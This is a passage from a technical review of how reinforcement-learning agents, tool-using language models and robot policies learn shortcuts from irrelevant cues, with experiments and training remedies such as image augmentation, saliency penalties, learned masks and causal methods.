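Causes can also combine during training. In policy confounding, a narrow range of experience leads the agent to rely on a misleading cue. When the actor and critic share a network, the actor can also pick up a cue from the critic. Changing the scenery can then show that the car relies on the lake, but not why it learned to. To find out why, researchers have to change the training, for example by varying the car's routes in one experiment and separating its actor and critic in another.

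## Do tool-using language models and robots fail in the same way?

Tool-using language models and robots fail partly in the same way as game-playing agents. Researchers can easily test why a language model relies on a cue by adding a few words to some of its training questions. Such experiments show that a tool-using model can learn the same sort of shortcut as a game-playing agent. Robots can learn shortcuts too, but many learn by copying people instead of seeking reward. In recent tests, a familiar scene or phrase often misled robots more than a new background did.

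### A label that triggers web searches

A tool-using language model can pause its answer to run a web search or a program, then continue with the result. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to use both tools. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which a search usually helps, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python program usually helps. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely. An attempt received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever tools the model used.

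The experimenters added a label to every factual question and left the maths problems unchanged, using a different label in each training run. One label looked like an entry in a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. The labels didn't make searching more useful, but in training they appeared only on questions where searching tended to help.

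To test for a shortcut, Yang and colleagues gave the model each maths problem twice, with and without the label, and calculated

ΔSearch = search rate with the label − search rate without it

The problem stays the same, so a large difference must come from the label. The problems were new ones from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and easier ones from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

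| Label used in training | DeepMath, without → with label | ΔSearch | GSM8K, without → with label | ΔSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 21.7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Web-index entry | 2.7% → 22.6% | 19.9 | 0.9% → 40.1% | 39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 7.7 | 1.2% → 21.3% | 20.1 |

The difference never exceeded 1.8 percentage points for the original model or for one trained without labels. The labels therefore had little effect until training linked them to searching.

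Checking only the final answers could miss needless searches. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems instead of 0.9%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the increase in searches, so needless searching probably doesn't explain all of it.

The shortcut also formed when the label was an imperfect guide. When 80% of the labelled training questions were factual, the answer-format instruction still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70% or below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Yang and colleagues suggest there is a threshold, though they trained only one model at each level.

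### Does a shortcut require skill?

In the reverse experiment, labels that suggested programming (a notebook header, the opening line of a Python script and the word "CODE") appeared only on maths problems. This time the model didn't start running needless programs on factual questions. The script line produced the largest increase, 5.2 points, but the same line produced a 4.1-point increase in a model trained without labels.

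Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to skill, arguing that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use reliably. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. To check whether the wording of the labels explained the contrast instead, they attached the programming labels to factual questions and the search labels to maths problems. The table gives the range of increases in needless tool use, in percentage points, over three labels and two test sets.

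| Label | On factual questions (accuracy rose), needless searches | On maths problems (accuracy flat), needless Python |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | 7.7 to 39.2 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Suggests programming | 0.0 to 3.5 | −0.3 to 5.2 |

Only one of the four combinations produced a large effect. That effect required both progress on the task and a label that suggested the right tool.

The claim about skill rests on one tool that the model learned to use and one that it did not, so any other difference between searching and programming could also explain the result. For example, if the model seldom ran Python in training, there were few Python calls for a label to become linked to, however well the model could program. The model could already solve more than half of the DeepMath problems before this training began, so Python may have added little reward. In that case, the result might depend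 on how much extra reward a tool brings rather than how well the agent uses it.

A better test would use maths problems on which Python clearly raises accuracy, or measure the search shortcut repeatedly during training to see whether it grows with factual accuracy. Several runs per condition would also help. In the model trained with the notebook header on factual questions, that header raised needless searches on DeepMath by 3.5 points, whereas it reduced them by 2.2 points in the model trained without labels. The first model may have learned a weak shortcut, but a single run is too little to tell.

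### A penalty for needless tool calls

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward:

Total reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged from the question and the tool call whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. A right answer after two searches judged needless earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with no tool calls. Models trained this way searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without a label, and solved about as many as before.

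Those problems never require a search, so the result doesn't show whether the model still searches when it should. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a cruder remedy, discouraging tool use in the prompt, also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, by a separate group (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), gives further evidence that rewarding only the final answer encourages needless calls. Rewarding efficiency as well as correctness reduced tool-calling turns by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without lowering accuracy. The group also tested existing models on maths questions that each could usually answer without tools. Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per question, ordinary open models 0.86, and a group including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged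 0.53. The models made these calls even though the tests contained no misleading labels, so a needless call is evidence of a misleading cue only if removing the cue also removes the call.

### Clutter on the screen

More capable agents also do worse when a screen contains something unexpected. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that operate websites or phone apps by clicking and typing. Six used GPT-5.5 and the other used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents attempted 207 tasks on clean screens and again with disturbances drawn from 42 types, such as pop-ups, delays and confusing labels.

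Each agent had three attempts per task. The share of tasks completed at least once fell for every agent, with relative declines of 13.8% to 78.6%. The best agent's share fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Unsafe actions also became more common. For the agent based on Claude, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

Many of these disturbances are relevant to the task, however, because they change the best action. If a pop-up covers a button, for example, the agent has to close it first. Changes to the screen's appearance reduced success least, by 16.0%, and delays and interruptions reduced it most, by 35.3%. Blurring the screen and removing its colour had almost no effect, while an incoming phone call caused complete failure. The agents seem to fail more because they struggle to recover from unfamiliar events than because they rely on the background.

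Fake search bars and deceptive video thumbnails are closer to misleading cues. They greatly changed an agent's sequence of actions even when it completed the task both with and without them, though some of the change may be ordinary variation between attempts. The experimenters didn't control how the underlying models were trained, so they couldn't trace the changes to a correlation in the training data, as Yang and colleagues could with their labels.

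### Robots that learn by imitation

Many robot policies learn without a reward. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and a network learns to predict their actions from what the robot observes. A spurious feature can improve these predictions, just as it can help a reinforcement-learning agent earn reward. Unlike that agent, the network learns nothing about the consequences of its own actions until it controls the robot.

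de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a network that learns to drive from recordings. Its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly. But when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian instead and drives better. Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

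An agent trained by reinforcement learning would lose reward for hitting pedestrians during training, so it would have a reason to abandon this rule, but it would have no reason to ignore a cloud that reliably marks a pit. Policy confounding also differs somewhat from imitation learning, because the agent's own habits narrow its experience, while an imitator inherits the habits and backgrounds in its demonstrations.

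To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a small symbol to Atari frames that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, networks that saw the symbol predicted new expert actions better than networks that didn't, but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't. When the two networks drove, the first covered about half as much distance as the second and had almost twice as many collisions.

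Copying the previous action is common enough to have a name, the copycat problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines. Its cause is still disputed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved and notes that one earlier study attributed it instead to a feedback loop, in which the network's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations. This resembles the question of whether the Duckietown car had learned a misleading cue or lacked experience.

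### The bookshelf experiment

An experiment with a physical robot arm in *CUPID* (2025) gives a clearer example of a background triggering the wrong movement. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The two motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal pull usually appeared with a white background and the vertical pull usually appeared with a different colour.

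In the test, the background was always white, while the number and positions of the other books varied slightly. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book then fell.

Using only 25 trial runs, the researchers next estimated how the policy's expected return would change if training gave each demonstration slightly more weight. According to these estimates, the harmful demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing such demonstrations made the dataset more balanced, and a policy trained on the remaining ones succeeded in 84% of trials. Methods that selected demonstrations by their apparent quality barely helped, because the horizontal pulls were smooth and consistent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same work, so it is not a replication.

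The kind of error and the effect of retraining both suggest that the background influenced the policy's choice. But the researchers kept the background white throughout the test, and removing demonstrations also changed how often each motion appeared in the training data. Testing the same arrangement of books against the other background would show more directly whether colour controlled the choice.

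### New backgrounds, cameras and wording

Most recent general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a network pretrained on images and text, then learn from robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time.

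The table gives success rates for three of their ten models and two newer ones. The newer models are ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* (2026), and one from *ΔWAM* (2026) that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

| Model | New background | New wording | New camera position | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 26.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 78.5% | 61.0% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
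| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.4% | 81.5% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 94.1% | 83.9% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | 94.1% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

On the unmodified tasks, OpenVLA succeeds 76.5% of the time and the next three models 94% to 97%. A new background therefore lowers the best models' success rate by only a few percentage points. This is the closest counterpart to the background tests with game-playing agents, and OpenVLA's low score shows that not every model is this robust.

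Moving the camera differs from changing the background because it changes where every object appears, and the robot has to account for that to reach anything. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a model that lost only 1.1 points with new backgrounds but fell to 9.8% with new camera positions. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded 16.8% of the time. Both versions handled new backgrounds equally well.

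Good results with new wording can be misleading, because a robot that ignores its instructions will also handle rephrased ones. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, down from 97.1%, and π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 96.9%. In many LIBERO scenes, the objects on the table are enough to identify the task. The problem also appears outside LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions scored 44.6% on 24 other simulated tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them.

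Fang and colleagues then asked the robots to do a different, feasible task in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT did the new task in 0.4% of trials and the original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. As in goal misgeneralization, the robots kept their skill but used it for the wrong task. In one set of scenes, removing the object from the original task raised average success at the new task from 20.0% to 40.0%. The familiar object apparently drew the robots to it, although a less crowded table may also have helped.

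### Looking at the right object and reaching elsewhere

The Duckietown maps suggested that the car failed because its attention drifted to the background. A robot can also fail while its attention is on the right object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the object named in the instruction and put another in its old place. Five of six vision-language-action models almost always reached for the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but found the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

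A second test distinguished two shortcuts by keeping the scene the same but naming a different object in the instruction. Three models still went to the place they had learned for that scene. The π models responded to the new wording, but they usually went to where the named object had been in training instead of to the object in view.

Zhang and colleagues examined the transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each word or image patch draws on the others. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention going from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%, but the arm still usually went to the old one.

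They tested whether this attention affected the arm by blocking two routes from the instruction to the action. One route passes through the image, which lets the named object's current position guide the arm, and the other goes directly from the words to the action. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The unmodified model was therefore already using the object's current position, but the direct route often overrode it.

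In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict between them. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the other without retraining the model. In a larger test with moved objects, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

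### What large-scale pretraining changes

Pretraining on varied images probably helps robots recognize objects under new lighting or against new backgrounds. *StarVLA-α* (2026) credits its pretrained network for good results on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the standard tasks. But the design of the rest of the policy also matters. The model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* scored 18.3 points higher overall than a close competitor that also used a frozen pretrained network. Its designers attribute the gain to how they connected that network to the part that controls the arm.

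Robot training can also remove abilities that a model gained in pretraining. The π models all started from the same image-and-text network, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a named object when it moves. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 had lost this ability after its general robot training, before it learned any LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 had kept it. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which part of their training was responsible.

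Even a heavily pretrained policy can learn a new shortcut from a small set of demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0 on a physical robot arm, filming one task from one viewpoint and a second task from another. When they requested the second task from the first viewpoint, the robot often performed the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of tests that swapped the viewpoints.

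Xing and colleagues explain such failures by the way robot datasets combine many small collections, each with its own tasks and cameras. For two equally large collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as

Link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each collection, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link is one third. The viewpoint still reveals which collection a scene belongs to, however, and so rules out half the tasks.

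Overlap between the collections can remove that clue. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success in the swapped tests rose from 20% to 75% and the robot stopped performing the wrong task. Without overlap, adding variety can lower success. In a simulation with another model, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success to zero when each task had its own viewpoint.

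The most persistent failures on LIBERO-Plus also involve the positions of objects. ΔWAM succeeds in only 58.4% of tests with altered object layouts, compared with 94.1% with new backgrounds. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives the robot a structured demonstration to follow. This improved success by 23.5 points with new camera positions but by only 0.1 point with new layouts, where the demonstrated positions no longer matched the objects on the table.

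## Which training methods and designs reduce reliance on irrelevant features?

The most dependable remedy is to vary irrelevant features during training, so that they stop predicting the right action. Other methods change what the network learns to represent or hide part of the image from it, and several of the best also depend on varied images. Every method needs a way to decide which features are irrelevant. A designer may choose them, or the choice may depend on a collection of random photographs or the agent's own value estimates. If the choice is wrong, the agent either keeps relying on irrelevant features or loses information it needs.

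### More training levels

A level generator breaks a misleading correlation between an irrelevant feature and the task if it chooses the feature independently of the task. Suppose a game has 1,000 decorative details, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of marking the pits in each level. With four training levels, about four details would still mark the pits in every level by chance. With ten levels, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

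Real agents need far more levels than this, partly because the layouts differ too. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels. Scores on new levels rose with the size of the set, but some overfitting remained even at 16,000. In most Procgen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of these games, larger sets eventually raised training scores too, so the variety did more than prevent memorization.

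Training on more levels doesn't reduce reliance on an irrelevant feature if the generator always places it with the relevant one. CoinRun's levels vary in layout and artwork, but agents still ran past the coin when it was moved, because every training level had it at the far right. To prevent this, designers have to anticipate the correlation or build a generator that happens to break it.

### Randomized and altered images

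Domain randomization changes a simulator's textures, lighting or camera between episodes. Bertoin and Rachelson note that robotics researchers use it to transfer policies from simulation to reality. These researchers hope that a real camera image will look like one more variation.

Image augmentation alters the finished picture instead, so it doesn't require control over the simulator. Light augmentations shift or crop the image by a few pixels. A common strong one, random overlay, blends each frame o with an unrelated photograph x:

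o′ = ½·o + ½·x

The body that the agent controls stays visible at half strength in every blend, while whatever lies behind it changes each time.

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods on five Control Suite tasks. The agents trained with a fixed background. The easier test replaced the background with a video, and the harder one also removed the ground and the shadows. All the methods in the table build on SAC.

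| Method | Change to training images | Easier video test | Harder video test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 286 | 125 |
| RAD | Random crops | 568 | 119 |
| DrQ | Random shifts | 622 | 129 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 836 | 468 |

Crops and shifts made little or no difference on the harder test. They move the scene but don't change what the background contains, so an agent can still use it. Their benefit on the easier test may come largely from better learning, since plain SAC also did poorly on some of the unmodified tasks. Overlays are also limited, because they don't change the camera angle or how a body responds to force.

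Augmentation can also teach an agent to ignore something it needs. A ghost's colour in Ms. Pac-Man shows whether it is dangerous, so randomizing colours would hide that information. Bertoin and Rachelson found that covering random blocks of the image, a standard technique in image classification, often lowered scores in the three Procgen games where they tried it.

Strong augmentation can destabilize value learning as well. Q-learning adjusts its estimate for one state towards a target that it computes from its own estimate for the next state:

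target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the reward r is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the network values the same next state at 10 with one photograph overlaid on the image and at 4 with another, the target for the same step in the game is 9.9 with the first photograph and 3.96 with the second. The network can't fit both targets, and its errors then enter the targets for earlier states. SVEA (2021) avoids this by computing the targets from images without the overlay.

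When an agent plans with a learned model, an error in reading the first image carries through every step it predicts. Park and colleagues tested this with VIGOR, their addition to TD-MPC2, by changing only which images went into each training batch. The table gives average returns under unfamiliar distractions for two tasks from each benchmark.

| Images in each training batch | Control Suite | Robosuite |
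|---|---|---|
| All shifted slightly | 690 | 113 |
| All overlaid | 399 | 149 |
| All shifted and overlaid | 516 | 189 |
| Half shifted, half shifted and overlaid | 823 | 238 |

On the Control Suite, overlaying every image worked much worse than using no overlays. On Robosuite, where the distractions were more severe, even overlaying every image helped. Batches that were half overlaid and half lightly altered worked best on both, probably because the lightly altered images give the model a stable target while the overlaid ones add variety.

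### Training against worst-case noise

Adversarial training also alters the images, but it looks for the most harmful alteration instead of choosing one at random. For each frame, the algorithm uses the network's gradient to find a change, usually too small for a person to notice, that is most likely to switch the agent's action. It then trains the agent to act as it would have on the original frame.

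Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this leaves behind in Atari agents. For every state i in a set of episodes, the method computes gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the image would move the agent away from its chosen action fastest. It then finds the one direction that these have most in common:

G = the vector z of length 1 that maximizes Σ (z · gᵢ)²

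Agents trained with a leading form of adversarial training still had such unstable directions. The training had replaced the unstable directions found in ordinary agents with a separate set that fluctuated far more over time.

Some weaknesses also carry over between agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), experimenters computed a harmful image change on an ordinary agent that played Crazy Climber, then applied it to adversarially trained agents in other games. The change cut performance by 54.6% in Road Runner and 65.9% in Pong. An agent can have both shared weaknesses and its own, so this result is compatible with the separate directions in the later study.

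Tiny worst-case changes also poorly represent the changes that agents meet in practice. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, looked for sensitive directions by more natural means, without access to the network's internals, and found ordinary agents more robust than adversarially trained ones. These experiments show that resistance to one kind of noise doesn't make an agent robust in general, but none of them identifies a background cue that the agents rely on.

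### Merging scenes with the same future

Instead of changing the images, a designer can change what the network learns to represent. One approach treats two scenes as the same if they lead to the same rewards. It uses a measure called the bisimulation distance, which for a fixed policy in a predictable environment is

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · d(s′, t′)

where s′ and t′ are the states that follow s and t. If a car is at the same point of the same street in two frames, and only the colour of the houses differs, the rewards match at every later step and the distance is 0. Differences in later rewards count for less, just as later rewards do in the return. In 2020, Amy Zhang and colleagues trained an image encoder so that the distances between its outputs matched these distances, which gives the encoder a reason to discard the houses.

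The method needs no list of irrelevant objects because the rewards determine what to merge, but it can use only the rewards from the training scenes. If the coin is always at the end of the level, nothing in the rewards requires the encoder to represent the two separately. Similarly, an office robot that enters the printer room only when someone has ordered copies could lose track of the order, because the order never affects the reward once the robot is in the room. Sparse rewards are also a problem, because until the agent has found a reward, every distance is 0 and training favors merging everything.

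### Training on the pixels that matter to the value estimate

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues developed saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), which turn the saliency map from a diagnostic tool into part of the training. The method computes a gradient-based map of the critic's value estimate and keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, typically between 2% and 5% of the image. It then adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

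penalty = [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a)]²

where M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest. If the value estimate is 8 for the full image and 5 for the masked one, the penalty is 9. The critic can reduce it by relying less on the hidden pixels. In a separate step, the encoder sees an overlaid version of the frame and has to help predict which pixels were important in the original. This encourages it to find the same objects against any background.

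Testing each part on its own shows how much the parts depend on each other. The table gives average returns over the same five tasks.

| Agent | Training scenes | Easier video test | Harder video test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Much of the improvement over SAC comes from learning the task better, as the first column of scores shows. But adding the penalty to mask prediction doubled the score in the harder test without changing the training score. Better learning can't explain that gain, so the gain is good evidence that the combination makes agents depend less on the background.

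The method's weakness is that it corrects the critic using the critic's own saliency maps. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the early maps being reasonably good. In Raileanu and Fergus's example from Ninja, a critic can use the background colour to predict how long a level will take. That critic's saliency map would include the background, so the penalty would preserve the critic's reliance on it. The designer also has to choose how many pixels to keep, and a share that suits a single pendulum may be too small for a street full of cars.

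### Swapping neighbouring features

Bertoin and Rachelson's local feature swapping alters the network's internal features instead of the image. The last convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each cell in a grid covering the image. Only during training, the method goes through the cells in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps each cell's whole list with a neighbour's. If jumping is right when an enemy is in one cell, it is probably still right when the enemy is one cell over, but a rule that requires a cloud in one exact cell becomes unreliable.

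On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, the method raised PPO's score on new levels of Bigfish from 4.3 to 19.2. It narrowed the generalization gap in 15 of the 16 games. But in CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder, scores on new levels fell by 8% to 11%. Training scores in those games fell even more, and Bertoin and Rachelson suspect the agents needed longer to learn.

Swapping weakens only the link between a feature and its position. A background colour that identifies the level fills almost every cell, so no number of swaps removes it. The experiments also give another reason to be cautious about saliency maps, because agents trained with non-local swaps generalized better than ordinary PPO agents despite having less focused maps.

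### Masks that the agent learns

MaDi (Masking Distractions) dims parts of the image before the agent processes it. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) added a small network that multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. This network makes the agent only 0.2% larger and has no training objective of its own. It learns from the critic's errors, which grow if the mask hides something relevant. Random overlays keep changing the background during training, and the errors also grow if the mask lets that background through, so the network learns to dim it.

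This account implies that the mask needs the overlays, and an experiment confirms this. The table gives average returns over six tasks in the harder video test.

| | No overlays in training | Overlays in training |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 (SAC) | 481 (SVEA) |
| Learned mask | 183 | 664 (MaDi) |

With a constant background, the mask added almost nothing. The background didn't contribute to the critic's errors in training, so those errors didn't train the mask to hide it. The reward signal alone therefore doesn't determine what is irrelevant. That also depends heavily on the photographs, because whoever chooses them decides which parts of the scene will vary.

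Grooten and colleagues define a distraction much like a task-irrelevant feature, but they apply the definition to one pixel at a time. Taken literally, this could make every pixel of a ball a distraction, because changing any one of them seldom affects anything, even though hiding them all would hide the ball. In practice, the mask has some protection against this because the critic's error depends on the whole masked image.

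The same group tested MaDi on a physical robot arm that had to point its camera at a red circle on a screen. When videos played behind the circle, MaDi earned 0.74 points per step near the end of an episode, and SVEA earned 0.47. On the plain screen, MaDi earned 1.95 and SVEA earned 1.18. Both kept about 40% of their reward when the videos were added, so MaDi's advantage on the robot seems to come from learning the task better, not from losing less when the background changes.

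The results from Grooten and colleagues also show why scores from different papers are hard to compare. In a task of spinning an object with a finger, SGQN scored 956 in its designers' easier video test but 592 when Grooten and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark. Across their six tasks, SGQN averaged 778 and SVEA averaged 845, whereas SGQN's designers had found it well ahead of SVEA. The two groups averaged their scores over different periods of training, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

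### A limit on how much the agent can see

AttentionAgent limits how much information the agent can act on, instead of learning a mask for every pixel. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how it cuts the image into patches and scores each patch by the attention it receives from the others, much as in a transformer's attention layer. Only the few highest-scoring patches reach the part of the agent that chooses actions. This selection blocks the gradients that normally train a network, so Tang and Ha used a search method that doesn't need them. The agent has about a thousandth as many adjustable parameters as conventional ones.

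In a car-racing game, an agent with a narrow attention bottleneck attended mostly to the edges of the road. It drove about as well when the colours were altered or bars were added to the sides of the screen, but it failed when a video replaced the grass. When random noise replaced the grass, the agent selected only patches of noise. A narrow bottleneck excludes most of the scene, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will select the relevant parts.

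Tang and Ha also trained an agent from scratch on the noisy background. It got around the track, though not very well, while still attending only to the noise. It had apparently learned to locate the road from the number of noise patches it selected on each side. Someone looking at those patches would have concluded that the agent was ignoring its task.

### Masks that show only objects

Another option is to decide in advance that only the objects in a scene matter. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) did this with OCCAM, presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. A tool built for Atari games locates the objects, and OCCAM blacks out everything outside their bounding boxes. One version keeps each object's appearance, and another replaces every object with a plain white box. PPO agents learned from these masked images, ordinary greyscale frames or a list of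 object properties such as positions and sizes.

| Input | Pong, normal opponent | Pong, opponent freezes | River Raid, normal river | River Raid, changed river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 21 | −4 | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Objects with their appearance | 21 | 20 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21 | 11 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | not reported | not reported |

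The Pong result is surprising because the misleading cue, the opponent's paddle, is an object and so stays visible under the mask. Yet agents that saw the masked images hardly used it as a shortcut, while agents that received a list of objects failed completely. The designers suggest that a convolutional network can more easily relate things that are close together in an image, such as the ball and the agent's own paddle when they meet. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to read as the ball's. This explanation is plausible but untested, and each result comes from only three training runs.

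A mask can hide features that matter, as it did in the game River Raid. The player flies along a river and must avoid the banks, but the mask treats the river as background. Agents trained with the mask could still do well in the normal game because they could learn the river's course by playing. When the course changed, they lost about 63% of their score, while agents that saw the whole frame lost 15%. The mask had created a new shortcut, because agents that couldn't see the banks had to memorize their positions.

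A designer can't detect this problem from the training score, which rose slightly with the mask. The designer has to change the part of the scene that the mask hides and see whether the best action changes. The Atari tool also has information about which objects each game contains. A robot would instead need a detector that works in unfamiliar rooms, and any errors the detector made would carry over to the agent.

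### Using only causes

Causal methods try to identify the features that affect the outcome and use only those. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues demonstrate the benefit in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added eight numbers to the four that describe the cart and the pole. The extra numbers encoded the right action in training but were random in the test. An ordinary PPO agent scored 416 points in training and 15 in the test. An agent that received only the four real measurements scored the maximum of 500 in both.

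However, the experimenters told the second agent which features to use. The result shows that knowing the relevant features helps, but not how to identify them, which is the hard part when the input is an image. In a version with a heavier pole, the restricted agent scored 346 even in training, while the ordinary one scored 490. A shortcut can improve performance while the correlation holds, so an agent without it may score lower until both are tested in conditions where the correlation no longer holds.

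Some methods try to find the stable features by comparing environments. One of them, risk extrapolation (REx), adds a penalty for uneven performance:

total loss = average loss + β · variance of the loss across environments

Suppose a rule that uses the scenery has a loss of 1 in one town and 5 in another, while a rule that uses the road has a loss of 3.2 in both. The scenery rule has the lower average loss, 3 against 3.2. A penalty of β times the variance, with β = 0.1, adds 0.4 to the scenery rule's average and nothing to the road rule's, so the road rule now has the lower total, 3.2 against 3.4. If the scenery is equally helpful in every training town, the variance penalty does not discourage using it.

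The causal approach has been less successful with images. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained an encoder to separate a scene's content from its visual style and tested it in a car-racing game with heavy visual distractions. The agent scored −43.0 without further training and −13.1 after 10,000 more steps in the new conditions, both very poor results.

### The strongest current methods

The best recent evidence on control from images comes from Park and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, which tested nine methods on the same seven kinds of distraction. VIGOR ranked first, followed by SRM, a 2022 method that removes random spatial frequencies from the training images.

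| Method | Control Suite, mean | Robosuite, mean | Robosuite, middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 726 | 83 | 39 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 | 51 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 | 59 |

VIGOR leads by only 3.4% on the Control Suite. On Robosuite, its mean is 44% higher than SRM's, but the lead shrinks to 16% when only the middle half of the results is counted, and the margins of error then overlap. A minority of very good runs therefore accounts for much of the difference.

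In addition to using mixed batches, VIGOR trains the model to predict, from an overlaid image, the features that the encoder produces from lightly shifted images of the next few steps. Without this consistency requirement, returns fell by 11% on the Control Suite tasks and by 54% on the Robosuite tasks. VIGOR also did well when other strong augmentations replaced the photographs, so it doesn't depend on that one kind of alteration. It still performs poorly when the camera rotates.

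The comparison doesn't include SGQN or MaDi. SVEA appears in all three studies, but the methods can't be ranked by their margins over it because the tasks, distractions and training procedures all differ. SGQN beat SVEA by 60% and MaDi beat it by 38% in their designers' harder video tests, while VIGOR beat it by 7% in this comparison.

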